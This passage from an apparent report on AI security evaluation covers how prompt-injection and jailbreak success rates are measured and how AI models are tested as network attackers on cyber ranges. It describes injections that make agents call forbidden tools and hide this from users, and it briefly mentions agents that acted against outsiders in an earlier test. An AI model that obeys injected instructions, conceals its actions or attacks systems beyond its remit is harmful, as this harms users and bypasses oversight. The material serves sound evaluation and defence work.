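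These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested each defence on its original benchmark with whichever attack seemed most likely to work. They also gave the attacker plenty of computing power, since they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how much effort that would take. They point out that such tests can show that a defence fails but can't prove that it is secure.

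The same pattern appears in newer models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tried four families of automated jailbreak on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests. The models blocked nearly all attempts to disguise a request in a fixed way. Attacks that were revised over several rounds accounted for most of the successful attempts.

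The most recent evidence on prompt injection comes from Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). It uses 100 invented scenarios in which an injected instruction tries to make an agent call a tool unrelated to its task. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared a budget of 320 tries per scenario. When Google's Gemini 4 Argon was both attacker and defender, the defender resisted every attack in 87% of scenarios after 150 tries and in 66% after all 320. Within 150 tries, the weaker Gemini models succeeded against Argon in almost no scenarios, and two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, succeeded in about 3%.

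A resistance figure therefore depends on both the defender and the attacker, and it can go out of date when a better attacker appears, even if the defender hasn't changed. The 66% probably overstates the danger to Google's customers, because the researchers switched off the defences that normally surround the model. Most outsiders also have no unrestricted copy of Argon to attack with, though open-weight models tend to catch up within months.

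### Competitions with prizes

Large public competitions are another way to find attacks that no list contains. The company Gray Swan held one from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers among its sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by attacking anonymised agents built on 22 models. The 44 scenarios gave the agents simulated tools and rules, and participants tried to make the agents break the rules. More than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, and every type of violation occurred in every model.

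Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. Gray Swan then turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark. Models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attack per scenario, and most came close to 100% with ten.

A successor in late 2025 covered only indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models, with 8,648 successes. This time, the agent usually had to both do the harmful thing and give the user a final answer that didn't reveal it. Success rates ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

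The second competition had different models and scenarios, a harder criterion and, as explained below, apparently a different way of counting, so the drop from 27.1% to single figures does not show how much progress was made.

Attacks that worked on a strong model also tended to work on other models. The 44 benchmark attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. Testing a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones would therefore make it look almost invulnerable.

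According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held further rounds of the competition in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, followed by a three-week bounty for attacks on production agents.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a contest held in March and April 2026 between 21 attacking and 20 defending programs, all using the same small open model. In a baseline run of 50 battles per scenario, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven of the 21 scenarios and less than 20% of the time in nine, including three where it never succeeded. An average success rate across all 21 scenarios would therefore describe very few of them.

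### From AgentDojo to the system cards

Two older benchmarks still appear in many papers. AgentDojo, from 2024, plants fixed injections in the results that an agent's tools return. AgentHarm tests misuse by the agent's own user. Neither covers coding agents or agents that operate a screen, and neither receives regular updates. By the second half of 2025, nearly all of the best models scored so well on the fixed injection benchmarks that the results no longer distinguished them.

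AgentDojo's attacks are more dated than its scenarios. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 of the scenarios, with the model's normal defences switched on. An openly available adaptive attack from 2025 succeeded in two scenarios, and their own version succeeded in six, taking at most 25 tries on each.

The regular competitions have largely replaced AgentDojo for testing injection. Gray Swan selects attacks that worked on several models and runs them on new models, and developers publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany a model's release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives results for 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The table shows how often an attacker would have found at least one attack that worked.

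| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% at 15 tries, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the Claude models ran with filters that block certain requests or pass them to an older model, and other companies' models may or may not have had safeguards switched on. Google DeepMind's own safety report of October 2026, as cited by Kurakin and colleagues, gives recent Gemini models a success rate below 1% on attacks carried over from the competitions.

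Fable 5.1's rate comes from five successes in 7,124 runs, so it could easily have been half or double that. The rate also varied by type of agent. At 15 tries it was 0.0% for ordinary tool use, 0.3% for coding and 4.1% for operating a screen. The difference between types of agent was far greater earlier in the year. VentureBeat reported from the February card for Claude Opus 4.6 that attacks on a coding agent failed in all 200 attempts, while attacks on a screen-operating agent succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first try and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards cut the 78.6% to 57.1%.

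The attacks in the table are fixed. Anthropic leaves out models that competition participants had attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than its rivals. This exclusion is fair when comparing models, but it means the table shows how well they resist attacks developed on other models. In the card, Anthropic warns against relying on fixed benchmarks and adds adaptive tests for coding and screen-operating agents. These figures are one release old, because Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. Its card, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, has its own section on prompt injection.

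### What counts as one success

An attack success rate depends on what researchers count as a success and what they count as an attempt. In the late-2025 competition, participants tried attacks in 271,588 chats, saw the responses, and submitted 67,634 of the chats for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of the chats but 12.8% of the submissions, because people mostly submitted attacks that seemed to have worked. Dziemian and colleagues use the 3.2% figure.

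The attack success rate also depends on what is counted. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of chats, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35%. In the 2025 competition, the 62,000 successes were about 3.4% of 1.8 million attempts, but the published average is 12.7%, probably because the organisers divided by user sessions, which can contain several attempts.

An attack success rate depends on what counts as success. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it well enough in about 53% of those, which gives the published rate of 8.5% (0.16 × 0.53). If the harm is a deleted file, 16% is the relevant rate, because the file is gone whether or not the agent mentions it. If the owner could still reverse the action after noticing it, 8.5% is closer to the relevant rate.

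An attack may also count as a success in a test without causing any real harm. In the 2025 competition, a success could be a forbidden call to a simulated tool, which moved no money and leaked no real records. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions as the attacker's goal so that a model couldn't pass just by recognising a dangerous one. Their figures measure how often a model obeys the wrong party, but a model that obeys a stranger's request to log a blood-pressure reading might still refuse to send the stranger a password.

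A person or program also has to decide whether each attempt worked. A program can reliably check whether an agent called a certain tool with certain inputs, but deciding whether an answer conceals an attack takes judgement. The organisers of the late-2025 competition left that decision to a language model, which scored answers from 0 to 10. They based the pass mark of 7 on experience in earlier competitions and did not tune it on this data. Nasr and colleagues found that such automatic judges can be fooled, and checked their successes by hand. The 2026 jailbreak study counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed, which removes many false successes but probably some real ones too.

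Even a simple check of whether an attack succeeded can go wrong. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), attacks on agents carrying out multi-step browser tasks appeared to succeed in two of 158 runs. Both runs involved looking up a bank balance that had changed during the experiment, so the stored "correct" answer was out of date. After the invalid tasks were excluded, no attacks succeeded in the remaining 140 runs.

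### Many tries

If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A 2% success rate per email is much less reassuring when an attacker can send 50. The chance that all 50 fail is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%.

Real tries are seldom independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that model's attack success rates on another Gray Swan benchmark as 4.7% for one try, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten tries, which is close, and 99% for a hundred, which is far too high.

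The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder than others. If half of all scenarios can't be broken and each try on the other half has a 4% chance of success, the average is still 2%. But after 50 tries at each scenario, the attacker succeeds in only about 43% of them, because the tries on the unbreakable half are wasted. Sending the same text to the same model again adds little for a similar reason.

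An attacker who uses each failure to improve the next try, however, can do better than the formula predicts. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker had broken 13% of scenarios after 150 tries and 34% after 320. If its chance of success per try had stayed constant, it would have reached about 26%. Extrapolating from a single-try rate can therefore give an estimate that is too high or too low, so testers should measure the rate at the number of tries they care about.

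An attack that never succeeds in testing may still have a success rate above zero. If the true rate were 3%, 100 tries would all fail with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, then, 100 failures in a row can't rule out a rate of about 3%. After n failures in a row, the highest rate that can't be ruled out is approximately 3/n, which is about 2% for the 140 browser runs. In the same study, all 40 attempts to reproduce well-known attacks from earlier papers on newer models failed, so the true rate for those attacks could still be as high as about 7%.

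This upper limit applies only to attacks like those tested. The 40 attempts used techniques developed against older models. Even many more failures with those techniques would set no upper limit on what an attacker could achieve by developing new ones against the new models.

### Filters and false alarms

Blocking attacks is easy for a system that blocks everything, so a success rate needs a second number showing what the defence does to legitimate use. Suppose a filter catches 95% of malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and that one document in 10,000 is malicious. Out of a million documents:

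| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Let through | 5 | 989,901 |

The filter raises 10,094 alerts, of which 95 are correct, so about 99% are false alarms. If malicious documents were ten times rarer, as in the public web measurement described earlier, about 99.9% would be false alarms.

The owner of the email assistant, who receives forty messages a day, would see a false alarm every two or three days and a real attack about once in 250 days. If an alert only moves a message to a folder for the owner to read, the false alarms may be tolerable for a while, but by the time a real attack arrives, the owner has probably dismissed a hundred alerts and is likely to dismiss the real one too. If the filter silently deletes what it flags, the owner loses nearly three genuine messages a week.

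The filter's designer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for an alert, but the filter will then miss more attacks. The 95% figure also applies only to the attacks used in the test. Many of the injections that got past the filters in *The Attacker Moves Second* looked like ordinary business text, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate text. Nasr and colleagues still regard filters as useful against unsophisticated attackers.

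System cards give some evidence of this trade-off. During the injection benchmark, Fable 5.1's filters rerouted 23% of runs to an older model, including about half of the coding runs. The attack success rate was about the same with or without rerouting, but customers paying for the newer model might object. Coding scenarios full of attacks probably trigger the filters more often than everyday work does. In a separate misuse test, similar in scope to AgentHarm, Anthropic ran 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate ones through its coding agent, ten times each. The model behind Fable 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the legitimate ones. Opus 5 refused fewer malicious requests, 83.6%, and helped with more of the legitimate ones, 99.7%. Which is better depends on how the benefit of refusing more malicious requests compares with the harm of refusing more legitimate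 ones.

### When real attackers get fewer tries

Defenders sometimes reply that no real attacker works this way, because real attackers pay for each attempt, lose accounts when a provider bans them, and risk alerting the victim. Anthropic makes this point about its own adaptive tests, in which the attacker can practise on the exact scenarios and has many attempts. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, since participants could see the whole conversation and knew which tool call to aim for.

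The objection is sound when every try must go through the defended service. If a provider bans an account after five failed tries at 2% each, an attacker with one account has about a 10% chance of success and would need ten accounts to reach 64%. A provider can lower the risk by making new accounts expensive, without changing the model.

It is much weaker when the attacker can practise elsewhere. The stranger can fail 300 times on a private copy of the email assistant and send the owner only the version that worked. That version may not work every time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had come from, at least half succeeded again. At that rate, a message that took hundreds of tries to find would have an even chance of working the first time it was sent to the owner, or less if the owner's mailbox differs much from the practice one.

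An attacker who doesn't care which victim is compromised can also spread attempts across many people. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, sending one message to each of a thousand inboxes would compromise about 20 assistants, and no owner would see more than one suspicious email. If all thousand people use the same product, the outcomes may be closely linked, so that the message works on nearly everyone or nearly no one.

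Which attack success rate to use depends on the decision it will inform. The success rate on a fixed list of attacks is good for checking that an update hasn't reopened a known hole. To forecast a service's incidents, its operator needs to multiply the success rate of the attacks it receives by the number of those attacks, which no laboratory test can supply. A success rate within five or ten tries suits a service that actually cuts attackers off after that many.

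The adaptive worst case is the right measure for deciding whether a defence can be the only safeguard against an irreversible action, such as a payment or a leak of confidential mail. It is also the fairest test of any claim that a defence is robust. Nasr and colleagues think a defence does not provide real security if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day.

In the email assistant's threat model, the attacker has practised on another copy of the assistant, so the designer needs a two-part test. First, testers make many attempts to attack a copy and keep their most effective message. Then they send that message once to each of several hundred invented mailboxes that they did not use for practice. The success rate in the second part estimates how likely a prepared stranger's attack is to work against the owner, and the number of attempts in the first part gives some idea of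 how many strangers will make the effort.

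## Testing models as attackers, from set puzzles to simulated networks

The email assistant's threat model assumes an attacker who has a capable model without safeguards. Testers find out how capable such a model is by having it attack a puzzle, a piece of real software or a simulated network.

These tests measure offensive capability, which is what a model can do against a computer system when someone directs and equips it to attack. The testers name the target, provide a scaffold with ordinary security tools, and switch off the safeguards where they can. The result describes how the model performs when a determined operator uses it.

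A model's willingness to help with attacks is separate from its skill, and can fall as skill rises. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra is the better attacker. If testers leave the safeguards on, they measure both willingness and skill, and cannot tell a refusal from a lack of skill. AISI reran the few tasks that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused, so that the refusals would not count as failures.

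Real-world harm depends on much more than a model's skill at attacking. An attacker must have access to the model, choose a victim, evade monitoring and gain something from the attack. Defenders can also use the same skill to find and fix flaws before anyone attacks.

### From questions to real software

The easiest tests to run are questions about security. AISI began with them in 2023, probing models through chat. A program can mark multiple-choice questions, though random guessing among four options still gets about a quarter of them right. A good score shows that the model has absorbed what people write about attacks, but not what it would do when its first attempt fails and the error message doesn't help.

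In a capture-the-flag task, testers hide a string, the flag, in a target system, and the model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve it. The flag can't be guessed, and a program can check it instantly. AISI has 96 such tasks at four levels of difficulty, and uses 70 of them to compare models with older ones. Eighteen of the 70 suit a technical person with little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst, eight call for ten or more years of experience, and the other 44 fall in between.

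No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at such tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

AISI also estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that this length doubled every 4.7 months for the best models between late 2024 and February 2026, and reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond the trend.

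The tasks can't measure the upper limit of the new models' abilities. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI had timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest, so the time scale was least precise for the longest tasks, the range the new models had reached. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* likewise suggests that capture-the-flag tasks may be close to saturation, the point at which the best models all score too well for a test to separate them.

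Flag tasks are also artificial in ways that making them harder would not fix. The author makes sure that a solution exists, the solver knows this, and the work ends when the solver finds the flag.

Tests that use real software are somewhat less artificial. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built the benchmark CyberGym from 1,507 known flaws in 188 open-source projects. The agent receives a description of a flaw and the program's source code from before the repair, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. A checking program runs the input on both the old version and the repaired one, and only the old one should fail. The code is as large and untidy as real code usually is, but the agent still knows that a flaw exists and roughly what it is. Triggering a flaw also falls far short of using it to take over a computer, which is closer to what another benchmark,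 ExploitGym, measures.

Tests that use known flaws have another drawback, because descriptions and fixes for those flaws are on the web and a model may have read them during training. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on a third benchmark, ExploitBench, but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Memory probably explains part of the difference, but the new flaws may also be harder, since the benchmark's makers rebuilt it after the old version had become too easy.

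### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

An intrusion takes many steps, most of which depend on earlier ones. AISI tests whether a model can keep going through these steps by using cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model has to plan an attack, carry it out and recover from its mistakes without help.

A long chain of steps is hard to complete even if each step is easy. If a model had a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps and could not retry, it would finish the chain only about 19% of the time (0.95³²). Models in a range can retry, so their results depend in good part on whether they notice a failure and try something else.

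The Last Ones is a 32-step attack, from reconnaissance to complete takeover, on a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. AISI planted the weaknesses and the route between them. The model starts with access to the network, and nobody defends it, so the test supports only limited conclusions about companies with a security team. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

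In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. By the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing the range, according to The Decoder.

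Each version of Mythos Preview had only ten attempts. If the two had been equally good and had finished nine of the 20 attempts between them, they would still have differed by three or more over a third of the time. Better evidence that the newer version had improved comes from AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which involves an attack on an industrial control system. The newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished it before. Both versions went by the same name. A capability test therefore describes the particular version tested, and a developer can change that version without announcing a new model.

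On Cooling Tower, the original version got stuck among the range's ordinary office computers and never properly reached the industrial equipment. AISI therefore warns against concluding from this failure that the model was bad at attacking such equipment.

Step counts can overstate progress. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's earlier study of the two ranges, tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Its best run on The Last Ones completed 22 of the 32 steps. The study estimated that an expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole range, so 69% of the steps made up only 43% of the work. An average of 22 steps therefore leaves more than half the work undone. These human times are uncertain, and a later estimate for the whole range was 20 hours.

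### What more tokens buy

Every run has a token budget, a limit on how much text the model may process before the testers stop it. On the two ranges the limit was 100 million tokens, and models were still making progress when they reached it. In the seven-model study, performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the budget:

steps completed ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

Each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of steps, whatever the starting budget. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million, a gain of about 6. At that rate, doubling the budget adds a little under two steps.

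It is therefore hard to state what a model can do, because the answer depends on how much the attacker spends. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. Buying more tokens takes no skill, and a ransomware gang could easily outspend the laboratory.

Opus 4.6 would need another 16 steps to finish The Last Ones. If the formula continued to hold, that would mean multiplying the budget by 10 to the power of 16/6, or about 460, to 46 billion tokens, at a cost of roughly $39,000. Nobody has shown that the formula holds that far, and a single step that the model cannot do would stop it however much was spent. Mythos Preview completed six more steps than Opus 4.6 on the same budget, about as many as Opus 4.6 would have gained from ten times the tokens.

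Testers set budgets for two purposes, which require different limits. To compare models over several years, they need the same limit each time, preferably a low one that old models could use and new ones don't exhaust. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task for its time estimates, and says that this understates what the models can do. Without the limit, recent models succeed too often for the calculation to work. To estimate what an attacker could achieve, testers need to allow as large a budget as the attacker might have.

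### Zero Energy

By the summer, The Last Ones had almost stopped being useful as a test. It also contained a planted route, so it could not show whether a model could succeed without one. To find out, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with no deliberately planted way in. It simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the design.

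The network had three separately administered parts (corporate, management and research), and each model had to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists defences including encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software that protects individual machines. The models received the objective but no advice on how to reach it.

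AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, announced that both models had succeeded in every completed run.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | None |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. At 95% confidence, 12 successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least about 78%, and 11 in 11 imply at least about 76%. Even these lower rates would be remarkable for a network with no intended way in.

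The five hours reported in headlines was the time of the fastest of 12 runs, and the median was nearly three times as long. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the fastest run's exact time as 5 hours 18 minutes and its estimated cost as $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that comparing those five hours with the five months spent building the test also makes little sense, since building a test and passing it are different jobs. The useful comparison would be with a human team attacking the same network.

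AISI was more struck by the models' methods. They formed hypotheses about the systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges, perhaps partly because a model has less need to do research when a route has been planted for it.

Four features of the set-up affect what one can conclude.

Most importantly, a misconfiguration let the models reach internal services from the beginning, though without login credentials. AISI had meant them to start outside the protected part of the network. It regards the actual starting point as equivalent to that of an attacker who has already gained a foothold, so the runs are good evidence about spreading through a network but weak evidence about breaking into one. The mistake matters less where real intruders can gain a foothold easily, as they often do, for instance with a stolen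 password. The next version will test the two starting points separately.

The defences were also weaker than "hardened" may suggest. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was turned off because it worked badly in the simulation. The systems also lacked security updates issued from September onwards, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to alerts, so the runs cannot show whether the models would have got as far against an active defender.

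AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards. OpenAI tightened the safeguards when it released GPT-6.2 Astra and vets customers who want fuller access, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same results. Disabling safeguards is reasonable in a test of capability, but it means the results don't show what most customers could do with the public product.

The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. A larger network has more ways in but takes longer to explore, and it isn't obvious which effect would be greater.

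The models were also at a disadvantage because they had no internet access, which a real attacker would have. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute tightened such access after agents in an earlier test acted against outsiders. Better scaffolds, bigger budgets or a human guide might also have improved the results. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", which is fair for Zero Energy itself, but the same models could do worse on a network with active defenders.

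OpenAI had already put GPT-6.2 Astra in the "Critical" category for cyber security, the highest in its risk framework. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new attacks from start to finish against hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI thinks its results support the rating, particularly on the second criterion.

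All 12 runs succeeded, which supports this criterion, but the support is weaker for the start of the attack because the misconfiguration made that part easier. The runs support the rest of the criterion well, since the models had only a bare objective and no planted weakness. They don't settle the first criterion, which concerns many different systems.

### Scores that cannot share a scale

A few months before Zero Energy, researchers at Fudan University published *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that anyone can use, partly because AISI's ranges are closed to outsiders. It divides an intrusion into two parts and tests them separately. In the web part, a model attacks 15 real web applications containing 110 vulnerabilities. In the network part, it starts from a foothold and tries to extend its control through eight simulated company networks with 156 internal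 machines. Some of the networks contain decoys or software that counters attacks. A separate program checks for evidence of success instead of relying on the model's report, and the testers reset the targets between runs.

GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's coding agent Codex did best of the six combinations of model and scaffold in the study, solving 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks.

AISI had also tested GPT-5.5, which finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The scores of 30% and 31.7% measure different things.

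| Test | What the percentage counts | Where the model starts | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Attempts that completed all 32 steps | Inside the network | None |
| Zero Energy | Runs that took control of the research computers | Outside by design, but with inside access in practice | Automated protection, no response team |
| AgentCyberRange, web | Vulnerabilities exploited in 15 applications | At the application's address | Those of the application |
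| AgentCyberRange, network | Tasks solved across eight networks | At an entry point | Decoys and protective software in some networks |

Suppose a model reliably completes the first 31 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones but always fails the last. It would score 0% if only finished attempts counted, but it could score 97% on a benchmark that gives credit for each task. Counting finished attempts is right for someone who wants to know whether a model can take over a network, but giving credit for each task shows progress before any model can finish.

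The budgets also differ. AISI limits tokens, while Liu and colleagues limit the number of steps an agent may take. One step might be running a short command or reading a long file, so steps can't be converted to tokens at a fixed rate.

Scores also depend on how much help the model receives. In the hardest version of the web tasks, GPT-5.5 got only the application's address and scored 16.1%. Hints about the location and type of the vulnerabilities roughly doubled its score, to 33.0%. It still failed on two thirds of them, so finding the right place to attack was not the only difficulty. On the network tasks, information about the network and its flaws raised the score from 31.7% to 46.3%.

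The count also leaves out working vulnerabilities that the systems found beyond the 110, including previously unknown ones in popular software. Those may matter more to a defender than the score. Liu and colleagues also report failures that a success percentage does not show, such as systems that set off decoys or behaved inconsistently between runs.

Model rankings also transfer poorly from one test to another. On a test by the consultancy Booz Allen, reported in The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, Claude Mythos scored 80, GPT-5.6 Sol 46, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 37 and Claude Opus 4.8 36. The one-point gap is not meaningful, but the near tie is surprising because GLM-5.2 had only matched Opus 4.5, a much earlier model than Opus 4.8, on AISI's ranges. The two tests may require different skills, or Opus 4.8 may have refused some of the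 work. If the safeguards were on, its score would reflect willingness as well as capability.

There is no shared standard for how much protection makes a system "hardened." Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against "fully hardened" ones. In AISI's tests, the same model solved the hardened network in every completed run. Both results can be true because the testers attacked different systems. Irregular also found that the model scored 100% on attacking simulated networks but only 52% on evasion. Its predecessor had scored 51% on evasion, so evasion barely improved even though other skills did. Zero Energy had no response team, so it did not test whether the model could evade one.

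The only sound way to compare two models is to test them on the same targets with the same budget and scaffold. AISI intends to do this by running other companies' models on Zero Energy. GPT-5.5 has been run on two benchmarks, but one shared model isn't enough to convert scores on one benchmark into scores on the other.

### Elicitation, and why a failure proves less

Elicitation is what testers do to get a model to perform as well as it can. It covers the token budget, the scaffold and tools, the wording of the instructions, the number of attempts, and how they handle refusals. Booz Allen's ranking shows how much it can matter. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of 18 models with a score of 13, but the ranking no longer held when the testers paired it with a cheap piece of attack software. An attacker who can get the same software has no reason to use the model without it.

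A test therefore relates to capability much as a fixed list of attacks relates to an adaptive attacker:

test result = success rate in the one set-up the testers used

capability = highest success rate in any set-up an attacker could use

Apart from luck and mistakes, a model's performance in a test can't exceed what it could do with the best set-up. A pass shows that at least one set-up works, but a model that fails might still succeed with a different one.

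Some invented numbers show the size of the difference. Before a test, suppose the odds are even that a model can take over a certain kind of network. If it can, the test brings this out 60% of the time. If it can't, it still passes 1% of the time, because of an error in the range or because it breaks the rules. Then

P(capable, given a pass) = (0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 98%

P(capable, given a failure) = (0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 29%

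A pass makes it nearly certain that the model is capable, while a failure still leaves more than a one-in-four chance that it is. If better elicitation raised a capable model's chance of passing from 60% to 95%, a failure would lower the chance that the model is capable to about 5%. Failures are informative only when the testers have tried hard to elicit the capability, and a company that wants to show its model is safe has little incentive to do so.

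A pass is strong evidence only while false passes are rare. If the false-pass rate were 10% instead of 1%, the chance that a passing model has the ability being tested would fall to about 86%. False passes can happen without cheating. RAND watched one model save time and money by building on a different model's progress against the same target. Testers who don't reset the target may therefore credit a model with another model's work. In a real attack, victims who clean up incompletely after a break-in may give later attackers the same advantage.

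Failed runs are also harder to interpret when nobody has planted a route through the network. If a range has a planted route, a failure is always evidence about the attacker's ability, because a way through exists. Without a planted route, the network might simply be secure. The Astra models' success on Zero Energy showed that it had a way through, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures there are evidence about Sol's ability. AISI still allows that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

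A failure is also more useful if the testers can find out why it happened. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It may have lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan, and AISI says the record of progress doesn't show which. Starting a new run just past that step would help. If the model then completed another ten steps, the problem would probably be that one step, which an attacker could get past with a little human help or a better tool.

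If any publicly available model passes a test, the owner of a real network can assume that attackers can do at least as much. Reports of a failure should give the date and describe the set-up, because a later attempt may succeed. When AISI reported on Mythos Preview in April, no model it had tried had solved Cooling Tower. A newer version of Mythos Preview then solved it.

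## How laboratory conditions differ from real deployments

A model that takes over a simulated network in every run might fail against a real company of the same size, because defenders there could notice it and cut it off. It might also do better than its score suggests if a skilled person guides it and it has weeks to work. Judging which is more likely requires comparing each condition of the test with the real deployment.

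### Three kinds of validity

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) borrows three questions from measurement theory. The first is whether a test measures the property it is meant to measure (construct validity). The second is whether the test setting resembles the setting people draw conclusions about (ecological validity). The third is whether the conclusion follows from the result (validity of the inference).

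A test can have one kind of validity and lack another. The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated intrusion, has good construct validity as a test of whether a model can carry out a long chain of dependent steps. It has poor ecological validity for a bank whose staff watch the network around the clock, because nobody watches the simulated network.

A realistic setting doesn't guarantee that a test measures the right thing. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which the institute's staff used models to look for security flaws in their own research platform. In one part, a model read the platform's source code, reported flaws and rated their severity. The code was real, but the number of flaws the model rated "critical" was a poor measure of how many critical flaws there were. An experienced engineer found that many of the flaws were less serious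 than the model had claimed or couldn't be exploited in practice.

People can draw the wrong conclusion even from a realistic test that measures the right thing. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had AI agents and ten professionals look for weaknesses in a university's live network. The best agent outscored nine of the ten. This doesn't show that AI beats 90% of professionals, because the study tested only ten people, who each spent about ten hours on one network.

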